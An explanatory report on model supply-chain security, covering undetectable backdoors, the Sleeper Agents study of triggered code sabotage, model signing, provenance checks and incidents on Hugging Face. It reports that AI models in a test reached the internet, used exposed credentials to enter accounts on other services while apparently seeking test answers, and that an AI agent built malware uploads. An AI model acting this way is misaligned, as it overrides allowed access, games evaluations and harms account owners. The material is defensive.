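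A backdoor is harder to deal with because it works through the model's normal operation. The model behaves well on almost all inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a secret trigger. Unlike the programs in Rice's theorem, a typical image classifier always finishes its calculation, so in principle an inspector could find every backdoor by trying every possible input, but there are far too many to try in practice. Even a picture of 20 by 20 black or white pixels has 2 to the power of 400 possible versions, a number with 121 digits.

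Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found in any reasonable time.

The first backdoor can be added to any classifier. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid cryptographic signature. If so, it gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, it behaves like the original. Only the attacker has the key needed to make valid signatures, so nobody else can find an input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist and that the inspector can only give the model inputs and look at its answers. Someone who could read the model's weights and structure might notice the part that checks signatures.

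The second construction hides a backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple models that use random numbers in training. The attacker chooses these numbers so that they only look random. To distinguish them from truly random numbers, an inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. The result doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model trained in the usual way.

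Later work extended the result and also found some defences. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) showed how to hide a backdoor in more general networks from someone who can read the weights. The attacker must first scramble the network with a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow for practical use.

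For language models, the evidence comes mostly from experiments. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple classifier could detect the behaviour from the models' internal activity, but they had planted the backdoors themselves, and an attacker's might look different.

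Defenders may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this can work when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function. The defender runs the model on several randomly altered versions of an input, which are unlikely to contain the trigger, and calculates the answer for the original input from the model's answers. Correct answers to the questions people ask a language model don't follow any such pattern, so people who download one still have to decide whether they trust whoever trained it.

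## What does provenance prove about a model file, and how is it checked?

A user who has decided to trust the people who trained a model still needs to know that the file on disk came from them. Provenance is evidence that shows who produced a file and how, and that nobody has changed it since. Checking provenance doesn't require understanding the file's contents, so the same method works for a pickle, a safetensors file or a chat template.

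Checking a pickle's provenance means checking whether it is exactly the file that an accountable party released. Comparing bytes gives a definite answer for any pickle, because an attacker can't alter the file without altering its bytes. Inspection looks for signs that a pickle resembles known malware, and no method of inspection can be right about every file. For example, an attacker can hide a harmful call behind a function that no scanner lists.

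Checking provenance also raises few false alarms, because comparing bytes flags a file only if it differs from the released version. But a match helps only if the user has good reason to trust whoever released the model. Attackers can release malicious models under their own names, and the check will correctly confirm that the files are theirs.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gave the classic argument that trust in code ends in trust in people. Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described a way to hide a back door in it by altering the compiler:

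1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and makes the compiled version accept an extra password, known only to the attacker.
2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code would notice this, so add a second piece of code. It recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces into the compiled result.
3. Compile the altered source once, install the new compiler, and delete both pieces from the source.

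The source code is now clean, but the installed compiler puts both pieces back whenever someone uses it to compile a new version of itself. Reading the source of the login program or the compiler therefore won't reveal either piece.

Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this would rule out trusting nearly all software, since the same trick could work in an assembler or in the instructions built into a processor. The lecture's subtitle is more practical, suggesting that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

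People already follow this rule when they load a model. Even someone who had read every opcode in a pickle would be relying on Python, PyTorch and an operating system they had not read, because of who publishes them. Checking a model's provenance applies the same standard to the model file. It helps less when the uploader is unknown and has no reputation to rely on.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a procedure in which producers make signed claims about their models and users decide whose claims to believe. If a claim proves false, users know who made it and can trust that producer less in future.

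### Integrity, authenticity and provenance

People often use "provenance" for everything a signature might show, but it helps to separate the properties, because each needs different evidence.

| Property | Evidence | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Digest | The file has not changed since somebody computed this digest |
| Authenticity | Signature | A particular party approved a file with this digest |
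| Provenance in the narrow sense | Build attestation | A particular party states that a certain process made the file from certain inputs |

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common way to compute one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. To make a malicious file with the same digest as a given model, an attacker would have to try about 2^256 files, a number with 78 digits.

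A cryptographic signature depends on a pair of keys, unlike the byte patterns that antivirus companies also call signatures. The publisher signs a digest of the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A build attestation is a signed statement about how the file was made.

CoSAI adds claims about a model's other properties, such as its score on a test. Here too, a signature proves who made the claim but not that the claim is true.

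### Why a digest beside the file adds little

Many websites publish a digest next to a download. Comparing the file with the digest catches accidental damage, but anyone who can replace the file on the server can usually replace the digest too. In 2021, Trail of Bits noted that some machine learning libraries could check a downloaded file against a digest, but the check was off by default and the expected digest was part of the file's own name, so an attacker could easily forge it.

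Hugging Face's command-line tool has a similar limit. It can compare a user's copy of a model with the digests on the site, which detects a corrupted download or a later change on the user's computer. It doesn't detect that somebody has taken over the repository and uploaded a different model, because the site then lists the digests of the new files.

A digest is more useful if it reaches the user separately from the model. For example, a programmer can write the expected digest into the program that loads the model, so that replacing the model on the server isn't enough to get a malicious file loaded. But every new version of the model needs a new digest, which also has to reach the user by a safe route.

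The Python documentation's warning about pickle suggests another method, HMAC, which computes a digest from the file and a secret key. An attacker without the key can't compute the right digest for an altered file. But checking an HMAC takes the same key as creating one, so a publisher would have to give the key to every user, and any of them could then forge a model. HMAC suits a program that reads back its own pickles, because the key doesn't have to be shared. It would have suited the websites that Python's developers were discussing in 2000, which stored pickles in visitors' browsers.

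Signatures solve this problem because the key used to check them can't create new ones. A user also needs to learn the publisher's public key or identity only once, and can then check every later release. That first step still has to be safe, because if the user takes the publisher's identity from the same page as the model, an attacker who controls the page can replace that identity.

### Signing a model and checking the signature

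The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which brings together companies that depend on open-source software, has a standard format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it in June 2025. The publisher's part has five steps:

1. Compute a digest of every file in the model, including settings and other supporting files.
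2. List each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. Sign the manifest with a private key.
4. Attach a certificate, a statement from a recognised authority that the matching public key belongs to a certain person, company or automated system.
5. Record the signature in a public log, if the publisher uses a service that has one, and publish it in a separate file alongside the model.

The user reverses the process before loading anything:

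1. Check that the certificate is genuine and names the expected publisher.
2. Check that the signature fits the manifest and, if there is a log, that the signature is in it.
3. Compute the digests of the downloaded files and compare them with the manifest.
4. Load the model only if everything matches.

CoSAI recommends one signature for the whole manifest because separate signatures could leave a user with a mixture of files that don't belong together. Signing only the weights leaves a larger gap. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly do this, which lets attackers alter the templates and other supporting files without invalidating the signature. Signing all the files and checking them when the model runs would prevent the attack the paper describes.

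The signature file has several layers. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main tool that produces these files, describes the manifest as a statement in in-toto, a standard format for making claims about software. An in-toto statement lists files and their digests, then makes claims about them. A second layer holds the statement and its signature, and a third adds whatever else a user needs to check them, such as the certificate. Because the signature file is separate from the model, publishers can sign any kind of model without changing its format.

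A pickle with a valid signature can still run code when it is loaded. CoSAI suggests that organisations add their own rules, such as a ban on pickles.

### One altered byte and one added file

Suppose a model has three files, each containing one word so that readers can reproduce the digests. Real files would be longer, but the digests would be the same length.

| File | Contents | Start of SHA-256 digest |
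|---|---|---|
| `data.pkl` | `hello` | `2cf24dba` |
| `config.json` | `test` | `9f86d081` |
| `tokenizer.json` | `abc` | `ba7816bf` |

The publisher signs a manifest that lists these three names and the full digests. An attacker who controls the server then tries to change the model.

| What the attacker does | What the user finds |
|---|---|
| Changes `hello` to `Hello` in `data.pkl` | The file's digest now begins `185f8db3`, which doesn't match the manifest |
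| Also puts the new digest in the manifest | The publisher's signature no longer fits the manifest |
| Also signs the new manifest with another key | The signature is valid but belongs to the wrong party |
| Leaves the three files alone and adds `extra.py` | The folder contains a file that isn't in the manifest |

The letters `h` and `H` differ by a single bit, but the two digests have no obvious similarity. An attacker therefore can't gradually adjust a file until its digest matches the target digest.

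The third attempt fails only if the user knows whose signature to expect. Sigstore's tool has no default signer, so the user has to supply the publisher's identity or key. A user who checked only that the model had a valid signature would accept the attacker's model.

A program that only went through the manifest line by line would miss the added file, because the three original files still match their digests. Sigstore's tool makes a second manifest from the files in the folder and compares the two, which reveals the extra file. The extra file matters because some libraries run Python files they find in a model's repository. Users can tell the tool to skip certain files, and the check doesn't cover those.

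A mismatch shows only that something has changed. If the publisher corrects a spelling mistake in a text file and forgets to sign the model again, the check fails just as it would if someone had added malware.

### Temporary keys and a public log

A publisher who signs models with a permanent private key has to keep it secret for years, and a thief who copies it can sign anything. Google (2025) argues that the average developer doesn't want to manage such keys or replace them after a theft. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models:

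1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated training system can identify itself in a similar way.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and is valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The publisher signs the model. Nobody needs the private key after that.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log and returns a proof that they are there.

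Users can still check the signature years later, after the certificate has expired, because the log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. Nobody can quietly remove or rewrite an entry, because the log only accepts additions.

The log also helps if an attacker takes over the publisher's account. The attacker can get a valid certificate and sign a malicious model, but this leaves a public record under the publisher's name. The record doesn't prevent the attack, and it helps expose it only if somebody checks the log. Sigstore advises publishers to watch for signatures they didn't make, and in October 2025 it was still developing a tool to do this automatically.

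With this method, users depend on Sigstore and on the company that runs the publisher's login, as well as on the publisher. Organisations that don't want this can run their own copy of Sigstore or use ordinary keys, since the OpenSSF format allows both.

With this scheme, users who check signatures don't have to trust the model hub to deliver the right files. The hub can still alter models for everyone else, so CoSAI's claim that the scheme completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is true only for users who check.

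### How somebody made the file

A signature on a manifest doesn't show how the publisher made the model. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the signing tool's development site, ralphbean distinguishes this signature from two other kinds of statement. One lists the model's ingredients, such as its training data and the models it builds on. The other describes the build process and usually follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for grading how carefully software producers protect their work.

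According to e3-core's *slsa.provenance*, the documentation for a Python package that implements the format, an SLSA provenance statement is meant to let users check that a file was built as they expected and let other people rebuild it. For a model, the statement might list the training service, the version of the training code, and the digests of the datasets and the resulting pickle. A company could then reject a pickle presented as its own model but built with unfamiliar code.

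The user still has to trust whoever signed the statement. The statement is better evidence when an automated training service signs it instead of the model's author, because the author then can't simply write something false. But signing protects users only if nobody has compromised the training system, as Google points out.

When a model is signed also matters. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. CoSAI recommends also signing at the end of training, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication, and the later signature would then cover the altered version.

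Rebuilding the file would be stronger evidence than any statement. If somebody else follows the same recipe and gets the same bytes, users no longer have to trust the publisher's claim about the recipe. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that volunteers can rebuild over 96% of the packages in one Debian release this way. But few people could afford to repeat the training of a large model, and even those who did would probably get slightly different weights.

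Repeating the conversion of a finished model takes much less computation than repeating its training. Many people run quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to take up less space, often by someone other than the organisation that trained the model. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. The original weights and any other data used in the conversion were available for 148 of them, but none recorded enough about the software and hardware to let others repeat the conversion reliably.

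The researchers then tried to rebuild the quantized files from four of these repositories. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in the main 4-bit format. They succeeded with seven of eight files after working out two missing details: a setting that affects how the program rounds intermediate results and, for some models, which parts the publisher had rounded more heavily. Until publishers record those details, a signature on a quantized model shows who published it but not that it is a faithful copy of the original.

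Converting a pickle to safetensors should be easier to verify, because it normally copies the numbers without rounding them.

### Signed commits and pinned revisions on Hugging Face

Hugging Face has its own, older way of showing where a file came from. Its repositories use Git, a system that stores each set of changes as a commit. Git lets people name anyone as the author of a commit, even Elon Musk, as Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* points out. To prevent impersonation, users can sign their commits with GPG, an encryption program, and upload the public key to their account. The site then marks those commits "Verified". If it can't check a signature, it marks the commit "Unverified", and unsigned commits have no mark.

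Hugging Face tells users that a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. Even the guarantee of origin depends on the site, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys. A user in the forum discussion *Location of Public GPG Keys* explained that Git's own checking command therefore gives different results from the website. Someone who sees "Verified" is relying on the company that also delivers the file. A digest stored on the same server as the file has the same weakness.

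Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) also note in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that signed and unsigned commits can alternate in one repository, so a signature on the latest commit doesn't show that the same person made the earlier changes. For example, a trusted user might sign a correction to a model's description when the pickle came from someone else's unsigned commit.

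A user can also pin a revision, which means requesting a specific commit by its identifier, a long code that Git computes from the contents. Without a pin, a program that asks for the latest version downloads whatever has replaced the old files, as Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains. A pin protects users from later changes, including those made by an attacker who takes over the repository. It doesn't show who made the chosen version or whether it is safe, so the user has to check both before pinning it.

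### Who signs models

Schorlemmer and colleagues counted signatures on Hugging Face and three other sites where people share software. The table shows their results for 2023.

| Site | What it distributes | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Containers | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
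| Hugging Face | Models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, the researchers found about 1,240 signatures among 2.02 million commits. Only 296 were valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits. The invalid ones aren't necessarily forgeries, because the site can't verify a signature if the user never uploaded the key. The researchers couldn't investigate because Hugging Face declined to give them access to the keys.

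Maven Central's signing rate is so high because it has required signatures since 2005. Neither well-known attacks on other software nor new government advice had a measurable effect on how often people signed. The researchers concluded that a site's rules matter most for how many people sign, while its tools matter most for whether they sign correctly. Docker Hub had no invalid signatures because its software handles most of the process. These findings suggest that Sigstore's temporary keys could reduce mistakes but won't lead to many more signatures unless model hubs require or automate signing.

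These figures predate the OpenSSF format, and nobody seems to have published a count for the whole of Hugging Face since. The known adopters are mostly large companies:

- NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own model hub, since March 2025, and describes NGC as the first major hub to offer this.
- IBM signs its Granite language models using Sigstore. IBM's *Signature verification* gives users the exact identity to check, but describes the feature as experimental.
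- Google has worked on signing for Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

An NVIDIA signature shows that NVIDIA published a file, but another company may have made it. NVIDIA's instructions use Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, as their example. A user who checks the signature learns that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, but still has to trust that NVIDIA obtained the right weights from Meta.

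### Do loading tools check signatures?

Sigstore's developers designed their tool so that hubs such as Hugging Face and libraries such as PyTorch could build it in. A programmer would save a model in the usual way, and the library would sign it automatically. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, writes that publishers such as NVIDIA sign models, but that checking the signatures after download is still a manual step.

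NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* shows how much work checking a signature can be. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with their digests, but users have to check signatures themselves. The user has to find out which version of the model the software uses, download that version, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate separately, and then run the checking tool. In the instructions, the certificate comes from the same NVIDIA service as the model, so saving a copy in advance is safer than downloading it again for each check. The user also has to make sure the software loads the copy they checked, not one it downloaded earlier.

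Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that automatically checks model signatures in Kubernetes, a system that companies use to run programs on many machines. The add-on checks a model's signature before a program starts and blocks the program if the check fails. It was still an early test version when the article was published, and it checks only programs that carry a certain label, so if somebody forgets the label, the program starts without a check.

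Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe, a widely used program for running models on Kubernetes, check a model's signature when it downloads the model. Under the strictest setting, KServe would not load a model whose signature was wrong or missing. If it loaded unsigned models, an attacker who controlled the server could get around the check by deleting the signature file. A milder setting would only display a warning, and Kliukovkin recommends it as a temporary step for organisations that are just starting to sign their models.

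Computing a digest is fast enough to be practical. In Kliukovkin's tests, downloading 140 gigabytes took about 37 minutes, and computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to that time. Reading the files again afterwards to compute it added 53%, or about 20 minutes.

With the faster method, another program on the same machine could change the files after the download but before the model loads. CoSAI therefore recommends checking a model immediately before loading it, as well as after downloading it. For a very large model, this means either accepting the longer wait or making sure nothing else can write to the folder in the meantime.

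## When does provenance mislead?

A file can be harmful even when its digest matches and its signature is valid. The user may be mistaken about who the publisher is, an attacker may control the publisher's account, or the publisher may have unknowingly signed an infected file. Provenance checks don't seem to have measured error rates as scanners do, so most of the evidence comes from individual incidents.

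Four precautions can help, though none of them works in every case:

- **Pinned digest:** the user's program accepts only a file whose digest the user recorded earlier.
- **Outside key:** the publisher signs with a key or login that the model hub doesn't control, and the user knows which one to expect.
- **Build attestation:** an automated system signs a statement of how it made the file and from what.
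- **Several signers:** the user's program refuses a file unless two or more independent parties have signed it, such as the publisher and a company that has examined the file.

### A false copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). Its Hugging Face repository was `openai/privacy-filter`. By 7 May, a different repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, topped the site's list of trending models. The security company HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's document about the model. The only real difference was an instruction to run a script, which installed a program that stole passwords, browser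 cookies and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count is therefore a poor guide to how many people ran the script. Popularity can also be faked in a day, though many users treat it as a sign that a model is safe.

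Only users who required a signature from OpenAI would have caught the copy this way. The check works only if OpenAI signs its models, because otherwise the real repository would fail it too.

A digest taken from the false page would have matched the false files, and a build attestation from the attacker would not have helped. A second signer could have stopped the attack by reading the script before signing. Pinning the repository would not have kept the script's behavior from changing, because the script fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, where the attacker could edit them at any time. The function that fetched them was named as if it verified checksums.

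### Old names with new owners

Most programs request a model from Hugging Face by the owner's name and the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a study from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register the same name. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old model's name, and programs that request the old model will get the new files.

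The change is easier to notice if the original owner deletes the account along with its models, because programs that use them stop working until somebody recreates the name. If the owner first transfers a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and programs keep working. If the old account then disappears and an attacker registers its name, the redirect ends and programs receive the attacker's model without any interruption.

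Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both still listed models whose owners no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, and gained access to the environment that ran it. On Google's service, that environment was a container with limited access to anything else. On Microsoft's, it gave them initial access to the customer's cloud account. Vertex AI also displayed a green check mark beside such models, which meant only that Google had confirmed they would run on the service.

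The researchers told Google about the risk in February 2025, and Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking them. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names an attacker could register. In September 2025, they wrote that the risk still existed.

Pinning a revision works well here because the attacker's repository doesn't contain the commit that the program requests, so loading fails instead of delivering the wrong model. A private copy, which the researchers recommend for sensitive systems, also keeps the program running. Checking a signature against a key from outside Hugging Face would reveal the new owner too. Hugging Face's "Verified" mark would not, because the new owner can upload a new GPG key and sign commits with it.

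Even an outside identity can change hands. If a company signs its models using an email address and later lets its web domain expire, whoever buys the domain may be able to get new certificates for the old address. Hubs change owners too. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) refers to NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face. Such a sale doesn't affect a publisher's own signature, but anyone who relies on the site's marks and warnings now relies on a company that also publishes models there.

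Few programmers seem to take any of these precautions. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied how software uses models that Protect AI had flagged. They searched for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files from 817 GitHub projects, and none of the patterns included a provenance check. Their method finds only common patterns, so a few projects may have checked provenance.

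### Stolen credentials

An attacker can also use a publisher's real account instead of an abandoned name. Programs usually upload models with an access token, a piece of text that lets them act for an account without its password. Developers sometimes publish these tokens by mistake, for example in shared code. Ohayon and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a leaked token to upload malicious files under a trusted vendor's name, so avoiding unknown publishers isn't enough.

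Software can now find and use such credentials with little human help. OpenAI (2026) reported that, during the July intrusion at Hugging Face, its models used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI found a few similar cases in other tests.

A pinned digest protects people who already have a good version, unless they update and copy the new digest from an account the attacker controls.

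An outside key helps if a thief who has the publisher's Hugging Face token doesn't also have the key. This is less certain when one automated system both signs and uploads the publisher's models, because somebody who breaks into it can do both. With Sigstore, the publisher has to protect a login account instead of a key. A build attestation also helps, because the token doesn't let a thief run the publisher's training service.

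Requiring several signers makes theft much harder if the signers are separate. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing each of two keys. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both is 1 in 10,000. But if both keys are in the same cloud account, stealing one probably means stealing the other, and the chance of stealing both stays close to 1%.

On Hugging Face itself, the thief's commits would lack the "Verified" mark, but so do almost all commits there.

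### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A break-in at the hub could put every account on it at risk. Hugging Face published its first statement about the July intrusion, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site), and had verified that its own container images and software packages were clean. It published a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

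The table combines the first statement with three summaries of the second: noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an article by the security company Elastic, and the personal website essay *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Material | What Hugging Face found |
|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering |
| Customer content in five datasets | The intruder had access to it |
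| An internal database | The intruder read it, but there was no sign of changes |
| A small set of source-code repositories | The intruder had permission to change files, but there were no unauthorised changes |
| Container images and published packages | The digests matched the expected ones |

A matching digest is direct evidence that a package hasn't changed, provided the intruder couldn't have altered the expected digest. Finding no sign of tampering is weaker evidence, because it depends on what the logs recorded and how thoroughly the investigators searched them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes a similar distinction for the software packages, where the intruder may still have been able to change one even though no unauthorised package went out.

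The source-code repositories matter because Hugging Face also writes libraries that load models. An altered library could run malicious code on users' machines, whatever the model format, and could disable any checks built into it.

The hosted models were probably unchanged. According to OpenAI, all the evidence suggests that its models were looking for test answers, and altering other people's files would not have helped them. For the same reason, the outcome is weak evidence of what would happen if an intruder wanted to infect models. noze also point out that the July report is the victim's own account, and that nobody outside had yet confirmed it.

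A user could check a model without relying on Hugging Face if they had a digest recorded before the intrusion, or if they had the publisher's signature and knew whose signature to expect. Everyone else, including anyone who relied on the site's "Verified" marks, had to trust the company. A pinned revision is weaker than a pinned digest in this case, because the user depends on the site to send the right files unless their program recomputes the commit's identifier from the downloaded files.

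An intruder can also keep tokens stolen in a breach and use them later to upload files through ordinary accounts. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

### A publisher who signs an infected file

Suppose a researcher downloads a malicious pickle, loads it without restrictions, and trains the model further. The malicious code runs on the researcher's machine and can alter every file the researcher saves there. The researcher then signs and uploads the new model. It passes every check under a reputable name, even though it derives from an unknown attacker's file.

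*Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, argues that attacks can happen at any stage, from collecting data to running the finished model, so somebody has to verify the files at every stage. A signature added at the end can only help detect changes made afterwards.

Pinned digests and outside keys don't help here, since they ensure that users get exactly the infected file. A build attestation helps in part if it lists the digest of the model that the researcher started from. If someone later discovers that this model was malicious, others can find everything made from it. But an infected training system may sign a false list.

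A second signature adds protection only if the second signer does independent work, such as scanning the file, loading it in isolation or repeating the build, rather than relying on the publisher's signature. Keeping the signing key on a separate machine stops hostile code from stealing the key, but the code can still get an infected file signed.

The best precaution is for publishers to treat other people's models as carefully as their own users should, by using data-only files, a restricted loader or isolation. Scanning a file before signing it also makes sense.

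People build on suspicious models. Nguyen and colleagues traced 419 fine-tuned descendants of the 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, had over 655,000 downloads and 24 descendants, some in the same pickle-based format. Most flagged models are harmless, so these numbers don't show that anyone signed or spread malware, but they do show how it could spread from a model to its descendants.

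### Fine-tuned, converted and compressed copies

A signature stops applying as soon as somebody changes the model, and people change models constantly. Ohayon and colleagues found over 36,000 adapters on Hugging Face for one image generator, FLUX.1-dev. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Stokel-Walker counts more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 that were labeled as having their safeguards removed. The companies that trained the originals are unlikely to sign those versions.

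Attackers can hide among these copies because nobody expects the original company's signature on them. HiddenLayer linked the false Privacy Filter to six other malicious repositories, five of which had names suggesting they were GGUF versions of models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026, JFrog found a supposedly fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 3.2 that contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights.

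Build attestations can link a modified model to its source. Suppose a company releases a model, a university fine-tunes it, and a volunteer compresses the result. The university signs a statement giving the digests of the company's model and its own, and the volunteer does the same for the university's model and the compressed one. A user can then trace the compressed file back to the company. If the university's statement is missing, the user can't learn anything about that file from the company's signature.

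A complete provenance chain can still mislead if anyone in it is dishonest or compromised. If the chain has three people, each with an independent 1% chance of being either, there is about a 3% chance that at least one is. With ten people, the chance rises to nearly 10%. Each step that adds another person therefore increases the risk, although having more people sign the same file reduces it.

Hugging Face has a simpler record, a tag that names the model an uploader started from. Nguyen and colleagues used these tags to trace families of models, but uploaders supply the tags themselves, so an attacker can name any respected model. Pinning the digest of a converted model ensures only that the user keeps getting the same conversion, while an outside key at least identifies who made it.

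Users can skip some of these steps. Someone with enough memory can download the signed original and compress it themselves, which also avoids the difficulty of repeating other people's conversions exactly. Adapters can stay separate from the model they modify, so the user can check the publisher's signature on the unchanged main model and has to trust a stranger only for the small adapter file. If that file is in safetensors format, it can't run code, though it can still change the model's answers.

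People who use finished software may not know that it relies on models whose origins also need checking. Nguyen and colleagues linked the flagged models to 185 software packages and over 1,200 applications on Hugging Face. A signature on one of those packages would show who made the package, but not where the model it downloads came from.

### Does provenance favour large publishers?

The known signers of models are mostly large companies, which already have reputations. A student can sign a model for free with Sigstore, but the signature ties it to a name that users don't recognise. If everyone accepted only famous signers, large companies would gain an advantage unrelated to the quality of their models, and public hubs would be much less useful.

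An unknown author can't quickly acquire a reputation, but can reduce how much trust the user needs:

- The author can publish the weights in a data-only format, using a model structure that is already in a well-known library, so that users don't have to run the author's code.
- The author can publish an adapter instead of a complete altered model.
- For a conversion, the author can record the exact software and settings, so that other people can repeat it and compare the results.
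- A better-known person or organisation can examine the files and add a signature.
- The author can sign every release with the same identity. This tells users nothing about the first model, but it shows that later ones come from the same source.

The first of these probably helps the most, because it prevents code from running during loading, whoever the author is. But it can't rule out a backdoor in the weights, so a user might reasonably choose a stranger's safetensors model to write dialogue for a game, but not to control an agent that reads email and runs commands.

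The objection is still partly right. Someone who needs a model for sensitive work will usually choose a known publisher over an unknown one with an equally good model. Reputation has this effect in most markets, but download counts and likes are a poor substitute for it, as the fake Privacy Filter showed.

### Does provenance only move the problem?

A user who relies on provenance has to decide whether the publisher is trustworthy instead of whether the file is safe. No calculation can settle either question, but the one about the publisher is easier to manage. Inspecting one pickle reveals almost nothing about the next, while a user can judge a publisher once, based on its past conduct, and apply that judgment to hundreds of files.

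A known publisher also has something to lose, because a reputation built over years can't be replaced quickly. The account behind the false Llama model was new. According to ThreatRoundup, the attacker returned under a different name five hours later with another malicious model, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, but new accounts are easy to create, and an AI agent was creating the uploads.

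People can also ask a known party to explain what happened and help repair the damage. After the July intrusion, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, reported the software flaw that had let them reach the internet, and began notifying the owners of affected accounts. This works less well when an attacker has stolen someone's identity, because people blame the victim first.

Finally, people can withdraw trust. If a publisher's key is stolen, the authority that issued its certificate can revoke that certificate. Every file signed with the key will fail the check, including malicious files that nobody has discovered yet. Sigstore's certificates expire almost immediately, so there is nothing left to revoke. Instead, users have to reject particular digests, or all signatures from the stolen identity after a certain time. The public log records when each signature appeared, which makes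 the second option practical and allows the publisher's older models to remain valid.

Revocation protects only users whose software receives the revocation notice before it loads the file. It can't undo what the file has already done. HiddenLayer advised people who had run the fake Privacy Filter's script on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password stored on it.
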